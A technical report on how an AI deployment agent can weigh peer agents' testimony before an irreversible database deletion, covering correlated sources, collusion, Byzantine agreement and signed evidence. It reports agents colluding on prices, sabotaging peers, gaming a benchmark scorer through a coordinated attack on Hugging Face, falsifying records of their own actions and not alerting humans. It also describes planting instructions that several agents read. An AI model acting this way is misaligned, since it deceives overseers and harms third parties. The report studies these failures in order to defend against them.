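| A backup of cust-old-1 finished last night | Backup service | The monitoring agent, which had not read the request, searched by database identifier and attached the job record | Job ended 01:52; query at 15:10 | Verified by the monitoring agent; the deployment agent has not repeated the query |
| The company could restore the data today | Backup service and a trial restore | The test agent answered, "I do not know. I have not tried a restore." | Answer at 15:12 | Not checked |
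| Apart from the backup job, no service has connected to cust-old-1 in the past 100 days | Access log | The monitoring agent found no readers, but the log covers only seven days | Query at 15:14 | Undecidable; 93 days of the log are missing |
| The owner approved deleting cust-old-1 | The owner | The documentation agent repeated the operations agent's message | Message at 14:40; answer at 15:16 | Unverified; nobody has asked the owner |

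If the owner replies at 15:30, the deployment agent adds the reply as a new entry in the owner's exact words, including any conditions. It leaves the 15:16 entry as it is, because the documentation agent had still only repeated the request.

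## Weighing the answers and deciding whether to act

Suppose all three peers confirm that last night's backup of the customer database finished. How much more confident the deployment agent should be depends on how often the peers would say this if there were no backup, and on how likely they are to be wrong together. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation. A real system would need to estimate them from past cases.

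### From answers to a probability

Let $T$ mean that the claim is true and $E$ stand for the peers' answers. The probability that the claim is true and the peers give these answers is $P(T)\,P(E \mid T)$. The probability that the claim is false and they give the same answers is $P(\neg T)\,P(E \mid \neg T)$. Once the answers are in, only these two possibilities remain, and dividing one by the other gives the odds that the claim is true:

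$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\neg T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \neg T)}$$

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which describe the deployment agent's belief before it asks anyone. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the answers are if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds of $x$ to 1 correspond to a probability of $x/(1+x)$.

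Suppose the prior probability that the backup exists is 0.5, so the prior odds are 1. Each peer confirms with probability 0.9 if the backup exists and 0.2 if it does not. One confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the probability to 0.818. If the peers answer independently, the ratios multiply, so three confirmations have a combined ratio of 4.5³, or about 91, which raises the probability to 0.989.

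The multiplication is valid only if, once you know whether the backup exists, learning one peer's answer doesn't help you predict another's. Treating dependent answers as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration, which counts the same evidence twice.

The probability that the backup succeeded also depends on the prior. If backups of this kind succeed on 95% of nights, the prior odds are 19 to 1, and one independent confirmation raises the probability to 0.988. The operations agent's own message may also justify a higher prior. But a prior based on what seems plausible can contain the same error as the peers' answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models more readily adopt a source's error when it matches an answer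 they already find plausible.

### When the peers may share one source

Now suppose there is a 0.5 probability that all the peers repeat a single source, which is as reliable as one peer. Otherwise they answer independently, as before. The likelihood ratio for $n$ peers that all confirm is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^n + 0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.2^n + 0.5 \times 0.2}$$

In both the numerator and the denominator, the first term covers separate answers and the second covers a shared source. For three peers, the ratio is 0.8145/0.104, or about 7.8, and the probability is 0.887. The ratio falls from 91 mostly because the denominator is larger. When the backup is missing, three separate peers would all say it exists in only 0.8% of cases, but peers relying on a single shared source would do so in 20%.

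| Peers, all confirming | Ratio if independent | Ratio if they may share a source | Probability that the claim is true, if they may share | Probability that they do share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.818 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 7.1 | 0.877 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 91 | 7.8 | 0.887 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 7.4 | 0.882 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 6.2 | 0.862 | 0.76 |

Ten peers who all agree are weaker evidence than three who all agree. Each separate peer fails to confirm a true claim 10% of the time, so ten separate peers would all confirm it in only 35% of cases. Peers who share a source are much more likely to be unanimous. As the number of agreeing peers grows, it therefore becomes more likely that they are repeating one source, whose answer is worth only 4.5. If peers always confirmed true claims, unanimity would not become weaker evidence as the group grew.

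Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. In their model, witnesses pick out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% if not. But a few line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and then witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and half of suspects are guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

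A biased line-up provides no evidence about guilt, whereas the shared source in the backup example is still somewhat reliable. The line-up is the better comparison when the peers may be repeating the operations agent's message. Suppose that if they are repeating it, they all confirm with probability 0.9 whether or not the backup exists. The ratio for three peers is then 0.8145/0.454, or about 1.8, and the probability that the backup exists is only 0.642.

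#### Finding out whether they share a source

The deployment agent gains more by finding out where the peers got their answers than by asking more peers. If what it learns lowers the probability of a shared source from 0.5 to 0.1, three confirmations have a likelihood ratio of about 27, and the probability that the account is true rises to 0.965. Without that information, seven more confirmations would have lowered the probability that the account is true.

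The content of the answers cannot in general show whether they share a source, because separate observations can produce identical reports and a single document can produce very different ones. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. In one experiment, language-model agents wrote up to 32 reports from the same evidence, and a program combined them as if they were independent. The program's estimated range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report but only 26.3% of the time with 32.

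Bara also tested a program that grouped similar reports to count their sources. Changing how the reports were written shifted its average count by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by only 0.04. The deployment agent therefore has to rely on the basis it recorded for each answer.

### The effective number of voters

Statisticians often describe dependence with a single number. Suppose $N$ peers each make an estimate, every error has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has the same correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

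$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr)$$

With $M$ independent peers it would be $\sigma^2/M$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Five peers with $r = 0.6$ therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent peers. Adding more peers cannot raise this number above $1/r$, or about 1.7 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related, and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

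The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated and that the answers are averaged with equal weight. Voting behaves differently from averaging. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that as more copies of one model vote, the result settles on the model's most common answer to the question, even if that answer is wrong.

The result also depends on what researchers measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two voters by a measure that counted only right and wrong answers, but between 4.2 and 6.5 by a measure of how varied the errors were. The correlation can also change. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report that thirty agents debating difficult multiple-choice questions produced no more variety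 in their answers than one agent.

#### Why the two models disagree

In the repeated-source example, the correlation between any two peers' answers is 0.5, the probability that they share a source. The formula then gives 1.5 voters for three peers and 1.8 for ten. Ten peers therefore score slightly higher than three, even though ten unanimous confirmations are weaker evidence than three.

Both results are correct. The effective number describes how useful a group is on average, before anyone has answered, while the likelihood ratio describes the answers received. Asking ten peers is worthwhile on average because they might disagree, which would show that they are not all repeating one source. If they all agree, the deployment agent has received the answers most typical of a shared source.

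Using the effective number as a count of independent confirmations is therefore a mistake. For ten unanimous peers, it would give a ratio of 4.5 to the power of 1.8, or about 15, when the correct ratio is 6.2.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, studied a less extreme kind of dependence, in which reports are imperfect copies of a source. For reports that are each right 65% of the time, they calculated that three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports when the correlation is 0.3 and 1.27 when it is 0.6. The formula for the effective number gives 1.88 and 1.36, which are close but somewhat too high.

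They also tested a common remedy, telling a model to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases where reports shared a source label but had independent errors. Their probabilities were typically off by about 0.2 with the instruction, but almost exactly right without it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction helped when the reports were exact copies and hurt when they were independent. The prompts specified how dependent the reports were, which a deployed agent would have to estimate. Once the agent has that estimate, ordinary code can do the arithmetic.

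### A claim that voting tolerates correlation near 0.99

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic about voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system gives each small task to several models and chooses the answer with the most votes. It aims for the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 failures per million tasks. They state that with 11 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the system can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99.

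The paper's own bound on the failure rate does not support this figure:

$$P_{\text{fail}} \leq (1-r)\,P_{\text{ind}} + r\,p$$

Here $p$ is the error rate of one agent and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the failure rate of the vote when errors are independent. As in the repeated-source model, the proof assumes that with probability $r$ all the agents are right or wrong together, and that otherwise their errors are independent.

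To find the largest tolerable correlation, set the bound equal to the target $t$ and solve for $r$:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{t - P_{\text{ind}}}{p - P_{\text{ind}}}$$

The paper instead gives $(p-t)/(p-P_{\text{ind}})$, which equals $1 - r_{\max}$, so its figure of about 0.99 is the share of cases in which the agents' errors must be independent.

With 11 agents, a majority is wrong about 5.8 times per million even if all errors are independent, so the vote misses the target. Another theorem in the paper gives 13 as the minimum number of agents for this error rate. With 13, independent errors would cause about 1.03 failures per million, and the largest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005.

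Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. At that correlation, the bound is about 4,000 failures per million. This is much better than the 50,000 expected from a single agent, but more than a thousand times the target. The true rate could be lower if the agents' errors overlap only partly, but the bound does not guarantee that it meets the target.

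Patel and colleagues also report reaching 3.4 failures per million in three business applications. They explain in an appendix that the failure rates follow from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors, so the rates are not evidence that the system tolerates correlated ones. The system adds agents only when the vote is contested, so if all the agents make the same mistake, there is no further check. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

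### How sure the deployment agent needs to be

Whether 0.989 or 0.887 is high enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. Let $p$ now be the probability that the claim is true, $G$ the gain from acting if it is true, and $L$ the loss from acting if it is false, both measured against doing nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

$$pG > (1-p)L \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

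Suppose the deletion saves $400 in storage and staff time, but losing the customer records would cost $20,000. Deleting is worthwhile only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 20,000/20,400, or 0.980. Three independent confirmations put the probability above that threshold, for an expected gain of about $180, while three that may share a source leave it below, for an expected loss of about $1,900.

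The deployment agent needs odds of 50 to 1. If it starts from even odds and its peers have a 0.5 probability of sharing a source, their unanimous agreement can never be enough, because its likelihood ratio peaks at 7.8. Three confirmations are enough only if the probability of a shared source is below about 3.5%. A direct check can be stronger evidence than all of them. If a query to the backup service shows a completed job 99% of the time when the backup exists and 1% of the time when it does not, that result has a likelihood ratio of 99.

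The threshold applies to the combined probability of everything that must be true for the deletion to be safe. The deployment agent also needs to know that the backup can be restored and that no service reads the database. If each of the three claims has a probability of 0.989, each meets the threshold on its own, but the probability that all three are true is only 0.968, assuming they are independent, which is too low. Each claim would need a probability of about 0.993 for the three together to meet the threshold.

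The deployment agent still needs the owner's permission, however high the probability. The figures for loss and gain need to include harm to customers and any legal duties, which are harder to price than storage. If the loss could be between $20,000 and $200,000, the threshold is between 0.980 and 0.998, and the deployment agent should use the higher threshold or leave the decision to the owner.

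### Dissent and "I do not know"

Suppose two peers confirm the backup and the third denies it. If every peer either confirms or denies, a denial has probability 0.1 when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, a ratio of 0.125. The three answers together have a ratio of 4.5 × 4.5 × 0.125, or about 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.717 that the claim is true.

In a larger group of ten peers, the repeated-source model gives a ratio of 6.2 if all ten confirm the claim, but about 95,000 if nine confirm it and one denies it. The denial counts against the claim, but it also shows that the ten peers didn't all repeat one source.

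Gunn and colleagues connect this effect with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. In an ordinary capital case, the court acquitted any defendant whom all 23 judges found guilty. In a simple model of such trials, the probability of guilt falls as the judges approach unanimity. The researchers conclude that a rule requiring a minimum level of agreement may also need a maximum.

However, the deployment agent should not treat a lone denial as reassurance. The figure of 95,000 depends on the assumption that either all the peers share a source or none do. If nine repeated one source and the tenth looked for itself, the ratio is only 4.5 × 0.125, or about 0.56, and the claim is more likely false than true, so the agent needs to know what the dissenting peer saw.

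An answer of "I do not know" can be neutral or count against the claim. The documentation agent has no access to the backup service, so it would give this answer whether or not the backup existed. The answer's ratio is therefore 1, and the deployment agent should leave it out of the calculation. Two independent confirmations from the other peers then give a probability of 0.953, which is below the threshold.

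The monitoring agent, by contrast, can search the service and would normally find a completed job. Suppose it answers "I do not know" 5% of the time when the backup exists and 20% of the time when it does not. That answer has a ratio of 0.25 and, combined with the same two confirmations, lowers the probability to 0.835. The deployment agent should ask why the search was inconclusive before it asks another peer.

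### Choosing a step that can be undone

The deployment agent usually has options besides deleting the database and doing nothing. It could disconnect the database from every service for a week and keep the data. This also needs permission, but a mistake would cost much less. Suppose that if the account is true, disconnecting the database gains $300, because the project can continue while the company pays for another week of storage. If the account is false, a service fails until someone reconnects the database, at a cost of $500. Disconnecting is then worthwhile if the probability that the account is true is above 500/800, or 0.625. Even the three confirmations that may share a source are enough to meet this threshold, with an expected gain of about $210.

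Deletion passes its threshold when it is better than doing nothing, but disconnecting can still be the better choice. At a probability of 0.989, the expected gain is about $180 from deletion and about $290 from disconnecting. With these figures, deletion is the best option only when the probability exceeds about 0.995.

The week also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the peers. If a forgotten service uses the database every day, it will fail and someone will notice. But a week without failures would not rule out that the quarterly finance export uses the database. The deployment agent can use the time to make a new backup and test that it restores.

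## When peers have reasons to confirm a false account

The calculations for the backup assumed that every peer reports what it believes. A peer may instead know that the backup is missing and confirm it anyway. Suppose there is a probability $c$ that the three peers have agreed to confirm the backup whatever the truth, and that otherwise they answer independently, as before. The likelihood ratio for three confirmations is then

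$$\frac{0.9^3(1-c)+c}{0.2^3(1-c)+c}$$

The ratio is about 91 when $c = 0$, 41 when $c$ is 1%, and 13 when $c$ is 5%. The deployment agent needs odds of 50 to 1 before it deletes the database. If it starts from even odds, three confirmations are enough only if $c$ is below about 0.7%, and few designers could show that the risk of collusion is that low.

Giving peers separate access to the facts is the best remedy for shared errors, but it doesn't prevent collusion. An honest peer that queries the backup service will find out that the project brief is wrong, while a colluding peer can make the same query, see that the job failed and still report success. The colluding peer's past answers may all have been correct, because it had no reason to lie about other claims.

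### Four ways to the same false answer

In explicit collusion, the peers agree through messages to confirm the account. For example, the operations agent might promise to support the monitoring agent's request for more storage if the monitoring agent confirms the backup. The deployment agent then receives several answers that all come from one agreement. But someone may find the messages.

Agents can coordinate tacitly, without exchanging messages. Suppose the company rates all five agents on whether the project meets its deadline. The test agent expects the others to confirm the backup, sees that a denial would only cause trouble, and confirms it too. Questioning the peers separately helps little, because each can work out what the others will say.

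Loyalty to a shared goal can distort a peer's answer even when the peer has no expectations about the other agents. A peer trying to make a migration succeed may leave out a doubt, or describe a backup that skipped two tables as "fine". Precise questions help because one like "Which tables did the job skip?" is harder to answer misleadingly without lying outright.

One attacker may also control several peers, by planting the same instructions in a document they all read or by posting under several names. Their confirmations then count as a single answer from the attacker, even though the peers haven't colluded. Unlike a shared mistake, an attacker can choose which claim the peers confirm and change their answers when the deployment agent changes its questions. Adding peers helps only if controlling several is harder than controlling one. If the peers are copies of one model that all read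 the same support ticket, it may be only slightly harder.

### Agents that fixed prices

Anthropic tested how readily agents collude in a pricing game with three to eight sellers. All the sellers paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Buyers choose the cheapest seller in this kind of game, known as Bertrand competition. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, which pushes the price down towards cost, but they would all earn more if nobody undercut.

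When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. Blocking private messages between peers therefore does not guarantee that they will act independently.

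The game is weaker evidence about false testimony because no seller had to say anything untrue, and all of them gained from high prices. They also played repeatedly and could see one another's prices, so a seller could respond to a rival that broke the arrangement. A peer that privately answers one question about a backup gets no such feedback.

Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost, and identical agents might choose the same price just because they reason alike. Reasoning alike doesn't always favour cooperation. Anthropic's agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

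### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the task is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared message board. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

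In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

#### A false belief about the task

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the programs. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified vulnerability. One agent passed this belief on as fact to a newcomer, who later directed hundreds of other agents.

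OpenAI did not run such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the nonexistent check by deception. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents did check some other claims. When one proposed a method for calculating flags, another extracted a real flag and confirmed it matched. When an agent predicted the next wave of system resets from very little evidence, others quickly showed it was wrong. The claim about the scorer was harder to test, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and normally could not see what happened next.

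Agents also skipped checks that they believed a peer had already done. The newcomer took its predecessor's notes as confirmation that somebody had already inspected some source code, and decided it did not need to look.

#### How many joined, and why

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, though some may have joined only briefly. That rate can't be generalized to all agents or all attacks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were often looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of one internal research model, so similar reasoning may explain some of their agreement.

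An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Most therefore had a reason related to their own task. But some agents risked failing their tasks to run experiments for the group, and others pressured those that hesitated. One reluctant agent received a message urging it to honour its commitment because the result would help hundreds of others. In Boots's study, a reminder of an earlier agreement was similarly effective.

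Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By contrast, no agent in Zhang's experiments made a prohibited edit after reading that a peer had done so. This may be because Zhang's agents read about one peer's action, while the agents on the board had hundreds of peers actively asking for help.

#### Objections that stayed within the group

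A few agents objected. One judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the board for consent to email a dataset's owner, and dropped the plan after a peer vetoed it as social engineering. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as permission.

No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated it as an authority, although its members were the agents whose conduct was in question.

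Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, so a transcript may not be reliable evidence of what a peer did.

The three researchers had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Comparing messages with actions

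Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, looked for collusion in both what agents say and what they do. They used tasks with a measurable shared goal, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients. In their definition, a group $S$ of two or more agents is colluding if its actions reduce the team's result by at least a chosen amount $\Delta$:

$$F_n(x^*) - F_n(\tilde{x}_S, \bar{x}_{-S}) \geq \Delta$$

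Here $F_n$ measures how well the team achieves the intended goal. In practice, $x^*$ is what the team does without collusion, $\tilde{x}_S$ is what the group does, and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ is what the other agents normally do. A group that caused the same loss through a shared mistake could also meet this condition. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent.

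The main experiment compared teams in which two agents had a private channel with teams that had only a public one. It measured whether the pair gained an advantage over the other agents, and a language model scored the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed in each way.

| Instructions to the pair | Gained an advantage | Collusion score rose by at least 1 |
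|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's combined reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first row as a sign of hidden collusion, in which the pair's actions favour it but its messages look innocent. However, they counted even the smallest increase as an advantage. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would still move up about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. The counts are therefore weak evidence that agents collude without instructions, and much stronger evidence that they collude when told to favour themselves. A private channel also gives a pair more opportunity for ordinary coordination, and the researchers could not separate this from the effect of secrecy.

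They also found "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude but often did not carry out the plan. Across the models, the scores for messages had only a weak negative correlation with the advantage gained (−0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with the instruction to favour the pair). Messages alone are therefore a poor guide to collusion. If the monitoring agent says that it queried the backup service, the deployment agent should look for the query in the service's own log.

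Reading messages can still help prevent collusion. In 40 paired runs with agents told to favour themselves, a monitor read the private channel and reported any collusive messages to the whole team. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Byzantine agreement

Computer scientists have developed protocols that let a group agree even if some members lie. A member has a Byzantine fault if it can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different members. In one version of the problem, a sender gives a value to several receivers. The protocol must ensure that all honest receivers settle on the same value and that, if the sender is honest, this is the value it sent.

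Without signatures, tolerating $f$ faulty participants requires at least $3f+1$ participants in total. For example, three agents cannot tolerate one faulty agent. Suppose the operations agent tells the deployment agent "delete", and the test agent reports that the operations agent told it "wait". The deployment agent can't tell which of them is lying. If the operations agent is honest, the deployment agent must settle on "delete", so it has to choose "delete" whenever it sees these messages. For the same reason, an honest test agent that received "wait" must settle on "wait". If the operations agent sent both messages, the two honest agents end up with different answers.

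With four participants, the three receivers can tell one another what they received and take the majority. If the sender is faulty, the honest receivers compare the same three reports. If one receiver is faulty, the other two outvote it. Five agents can therefore tolerate one faulty member, but tolerating two would take seven. Signatures relax this limit because they let a receiver prove what the sender told it.

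The method is useful for finding inconsistent accounts. For example, the operations agent might have told the deployment agent that the owner approved deleting the live database, but told the documentation agent that the approval covered a test copy. The deployment agent can discover this by asking each peer for the exact message it received, without a full protocol.

But the protocol only ensures that honest participants agree, without checking whether what they agree on is true. If an honest sender wrongly believes that the backup exists, every honest receiver will accept the same mistake. The protocol also works only if the number of faulty participants stays within a limit, and a single malicious document could push it past that limit by corrupting three copies of a model at once.

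### Paying peers for informative answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics, is meant to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them directly. It rewards each peer according to how well its report predicts another peer's. The simplest version gives a peer one point when its report matches the other's.

Suppose the backup has an even chance of existing and each peer independently sees a completed job with the same probabilities as before, 0.9 if the backup exists and 0.2 if not. When a peer sees a job, there is a 0.77 chance that another honest peer will report one. It therefore earns 0.77 points on average by telling the truth and 0.23 by lying. A peer that sees no job earns 0.72 on average by telling the truth and 0.28 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no peer can gain by being the only one to change its behaviour.

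But it is also an equilibrium for every peer to always confirm the backup, and then the answers carry no information. Peers even score higher this way, because every pair of reports matches and earns a full point, while honest peers average 0.75.

If backups succeed on 95% of nights, honest reporting is not an equilibrium under this simple rule. A peer that sees no job still expects another honest peer to report one with probability 0.69, so it scores higher by reporting one too. Other versions correct this by rewarding matches on unexpected answers more, but it is still an equilibrium for every peer to always confirm the account. Some versions compare answers across many questions so that a peer gains nothing by always giving the same answer. Even then, peers can score well if they all repeat whatever the operations agent told them.

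Peer prediction also assumes that each participant cares about its own payment. A language model may respond to points if they affect its training or if its instructions tell it to earn them, but other goals may matter more to it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face sacrificed their own tasks to help the group. Many of them thought they were unlikely to pass anyway, so they may have felt they had little to lose, but at least one still had a very large budget left.

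### Making false confirmations harder

The deployment agent can consult a peer with a different principal or interests. An agent that works for the finance department has a good reason to look for services that still read the database, because the department would lose its quarterly export if the database were deleted. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Similarly, the deployment agent should give less weight to confirmation from a peer that benefits from the deletion, but take its objections seriously.

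Opposing interests can distort accounts too. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to move the same software to a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. In several runs, agents built on Mythos 5 agreed to settle the dispute with a performance contest, but the agent that wanted Rust looked for neutral-seeming measures that would probably favour Rust. The finance agent might likewise exaggerate its need for the database. The deployment agent should treat the objection as a lead and check the records for the export.

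Choosing peers at random also makes collusion harder. If the monitoring agent always answers questions about backups, the operations agent only has to win over that one peer. Suppose six peers can read the backup service and two of them are colluding. If the deployment agent picks two at random after the request arrives, the chance that it picks both colluders is 1 in 15. Random choice gives little protection if all six peers share a loyalty, or if one attacker can reach them all.

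Occasional comparison with the source of record can deter false answers. Suppose a peer gains $g$ from a false confirmation that nobody discovers and loses $L$ if someone does. If the deployment agent checks a share $q$ of answers, lying does not pay when

$$q > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If the loss is 19 times the gain, checking 5% of answers is enough. Checks also help with peers that don't respond to penalties, because the company can stop relying on those it catches. But the sample must include important claims, since a peer may be honest about everything else. For a deletion that nobody can undo, the deployment agent should itself check the claim rather than rely on deterrence.

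In a test by Nakamura and colleagues, several adversarial agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague, such as that it was away all week. Belief in the claim generally rose in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. When the researchers gave every agent a record of the colleague's true availability, acceptance fell from 8 of 40 cases to none, although the adversaries sent about as many messages as before. With only 40 cases, the true acceptance rate with the record could still be as high as about 7%. The agents received the record automatically, so the test does not show that they would have looked it up themselves.

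Some peers need closer checks because they control more. In the hospital task, colluding groups achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that allocated shared resources. An agent that runs the backup service and also answers questions about it has similar power.

A lone dissenter needs a way to reach someone outside the group. In Zhang's three-agent teams, each agent was explicitly permitted to refer the matter to a human. Mixed-model teams did so 23 times in 21 episodes. All-Sol teams did so ten times, all to report a faulty tool in a single episode. Both kinds of team faced an impossible task, not misconduct by their peers, so the comparison doesn't show that mixed teams would report collusion. But the agents had a clear way to raise a problem, which some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack said they lacked.

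In the database project, each peer should be able to send an objection directly to the owner, and the other peers should not be able to outvote it. A malicious or mistaken peer could then delay the work, so an objection should pause the deletion only until the deployment agent or the owner has checked the evidence behind it.

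## Checking records and signatures instead of asking peers

The deployment agent may be able to read some sources of record itself. It then no longer relies on a peer's report, but it does rely on whoever writes the record. The operations agent manages servers and storage, so it may well administer the backup service and the machine that keeps the access log.

### Checking the three claims at their sources

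To check the backup, the deployment agent takes the database's identifier from the company's inventory, not from the request, and searches the backup service for jobs that covered it. It then restores the latest backup to an isolated spare server, because a successful job can still leave an unusable file, for instance if nobody kept the encryption key. The live database still exists, so the agent can compare the two copies table by table, including the number of rows and the newest records. The agent also needs to know whether the deletion will remove the backup, because some systems delete a database's automatic backups along with it.

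Before relying on the access log, the agent can connect to the database and look for its own connection in the log. If the connection is missing, the log misses at least some readers. If it appears, the log currently records that kind of connection, but it may have gaps elsewhere or earlier.

For the approval, the agent contacts the owner at an address from the company directory, through a channel the operations agent cannot write to. The question should describe the proposed action exactly because the owner is making a decision, whereas a question to a peer should leave out the expected answer. For example, the agent could ask the owner, "Do you approve permanently deleting the live database cust-old-1 after 18:00 today?" and add that the access log covers only seven days.

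*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a program that applies a similarly strict rule. The program accepts an approval only if the approval came before the action and authorised that exact session, tool and set of inputs. Approval to send one email does not cover a changed message or another recipient. But the program can check only what appears in its records of tool calls, so it could not detect an approval the owner gave by phone.

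### Messages that carry their own evidence

The deployment agent may have no access to some sources. PCM, short for Proof-Carrying Messages, is Ghosh's proposal for letting the requesting agent send evidence that it could not have written itself. It works as follows:

1. Before the requesting agent makes a tool call, the call goes to a signer, a service that holds the cryptographic keys and that the agent cannot control. The signer decides whether the call is allowed, asks a named person if necessary, and records the decision.
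2. A separate executor runs important calls and reports the results to the signer directly. If the agent runs a call itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. The signer adds every record to a log that the agent cannot write to.
4. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support each claim. The signer then signs the whole message in that agent's name and refuses to sign in any other.
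5. The receiving agent checks the signature and the records against keys it already trusts, without contacting anyone. It marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

The receiver can check that a record is in the log without seeing the rest of the log. The signer computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, repeating the process until one remains, and signs that one. For a log of $n$ records, the sender needs to supply only about $\log_2 n$ other hashes for the receiver to recompute the signed hash, or about 20 for a million records.

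A claim is unproven if it has no evidence or rests only on the agent's own report. The receiver should then treat it as the sender's word. A claim fails if its evidence is invalid or does not show what the claim states.

The first version of PCM supports four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a network address, and that it wrote a particular file. The owner's approval fits the second kind, but the backup would need a new kind. PCM cannot prove that nothing reads the database, because the sender chooses which records to disclose and could leave out one showing that something does.

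#### The evaluation

Ghosh built 926 messages from real tool runs, in which test suites passed or failed and people approved or refused requests. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. PCM accepted 10 of the lies, or 1.4% (95% interval 0.8% to 2.6%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. Google's Agent2Agent message format, without further checks, accepted all 712. Ghosh's models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712, largely because a sender can sign a false message.

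All 10 accepted lies relied on out-of-date evidence. In five, a test suite passed, then failed after someone changed the code, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten.

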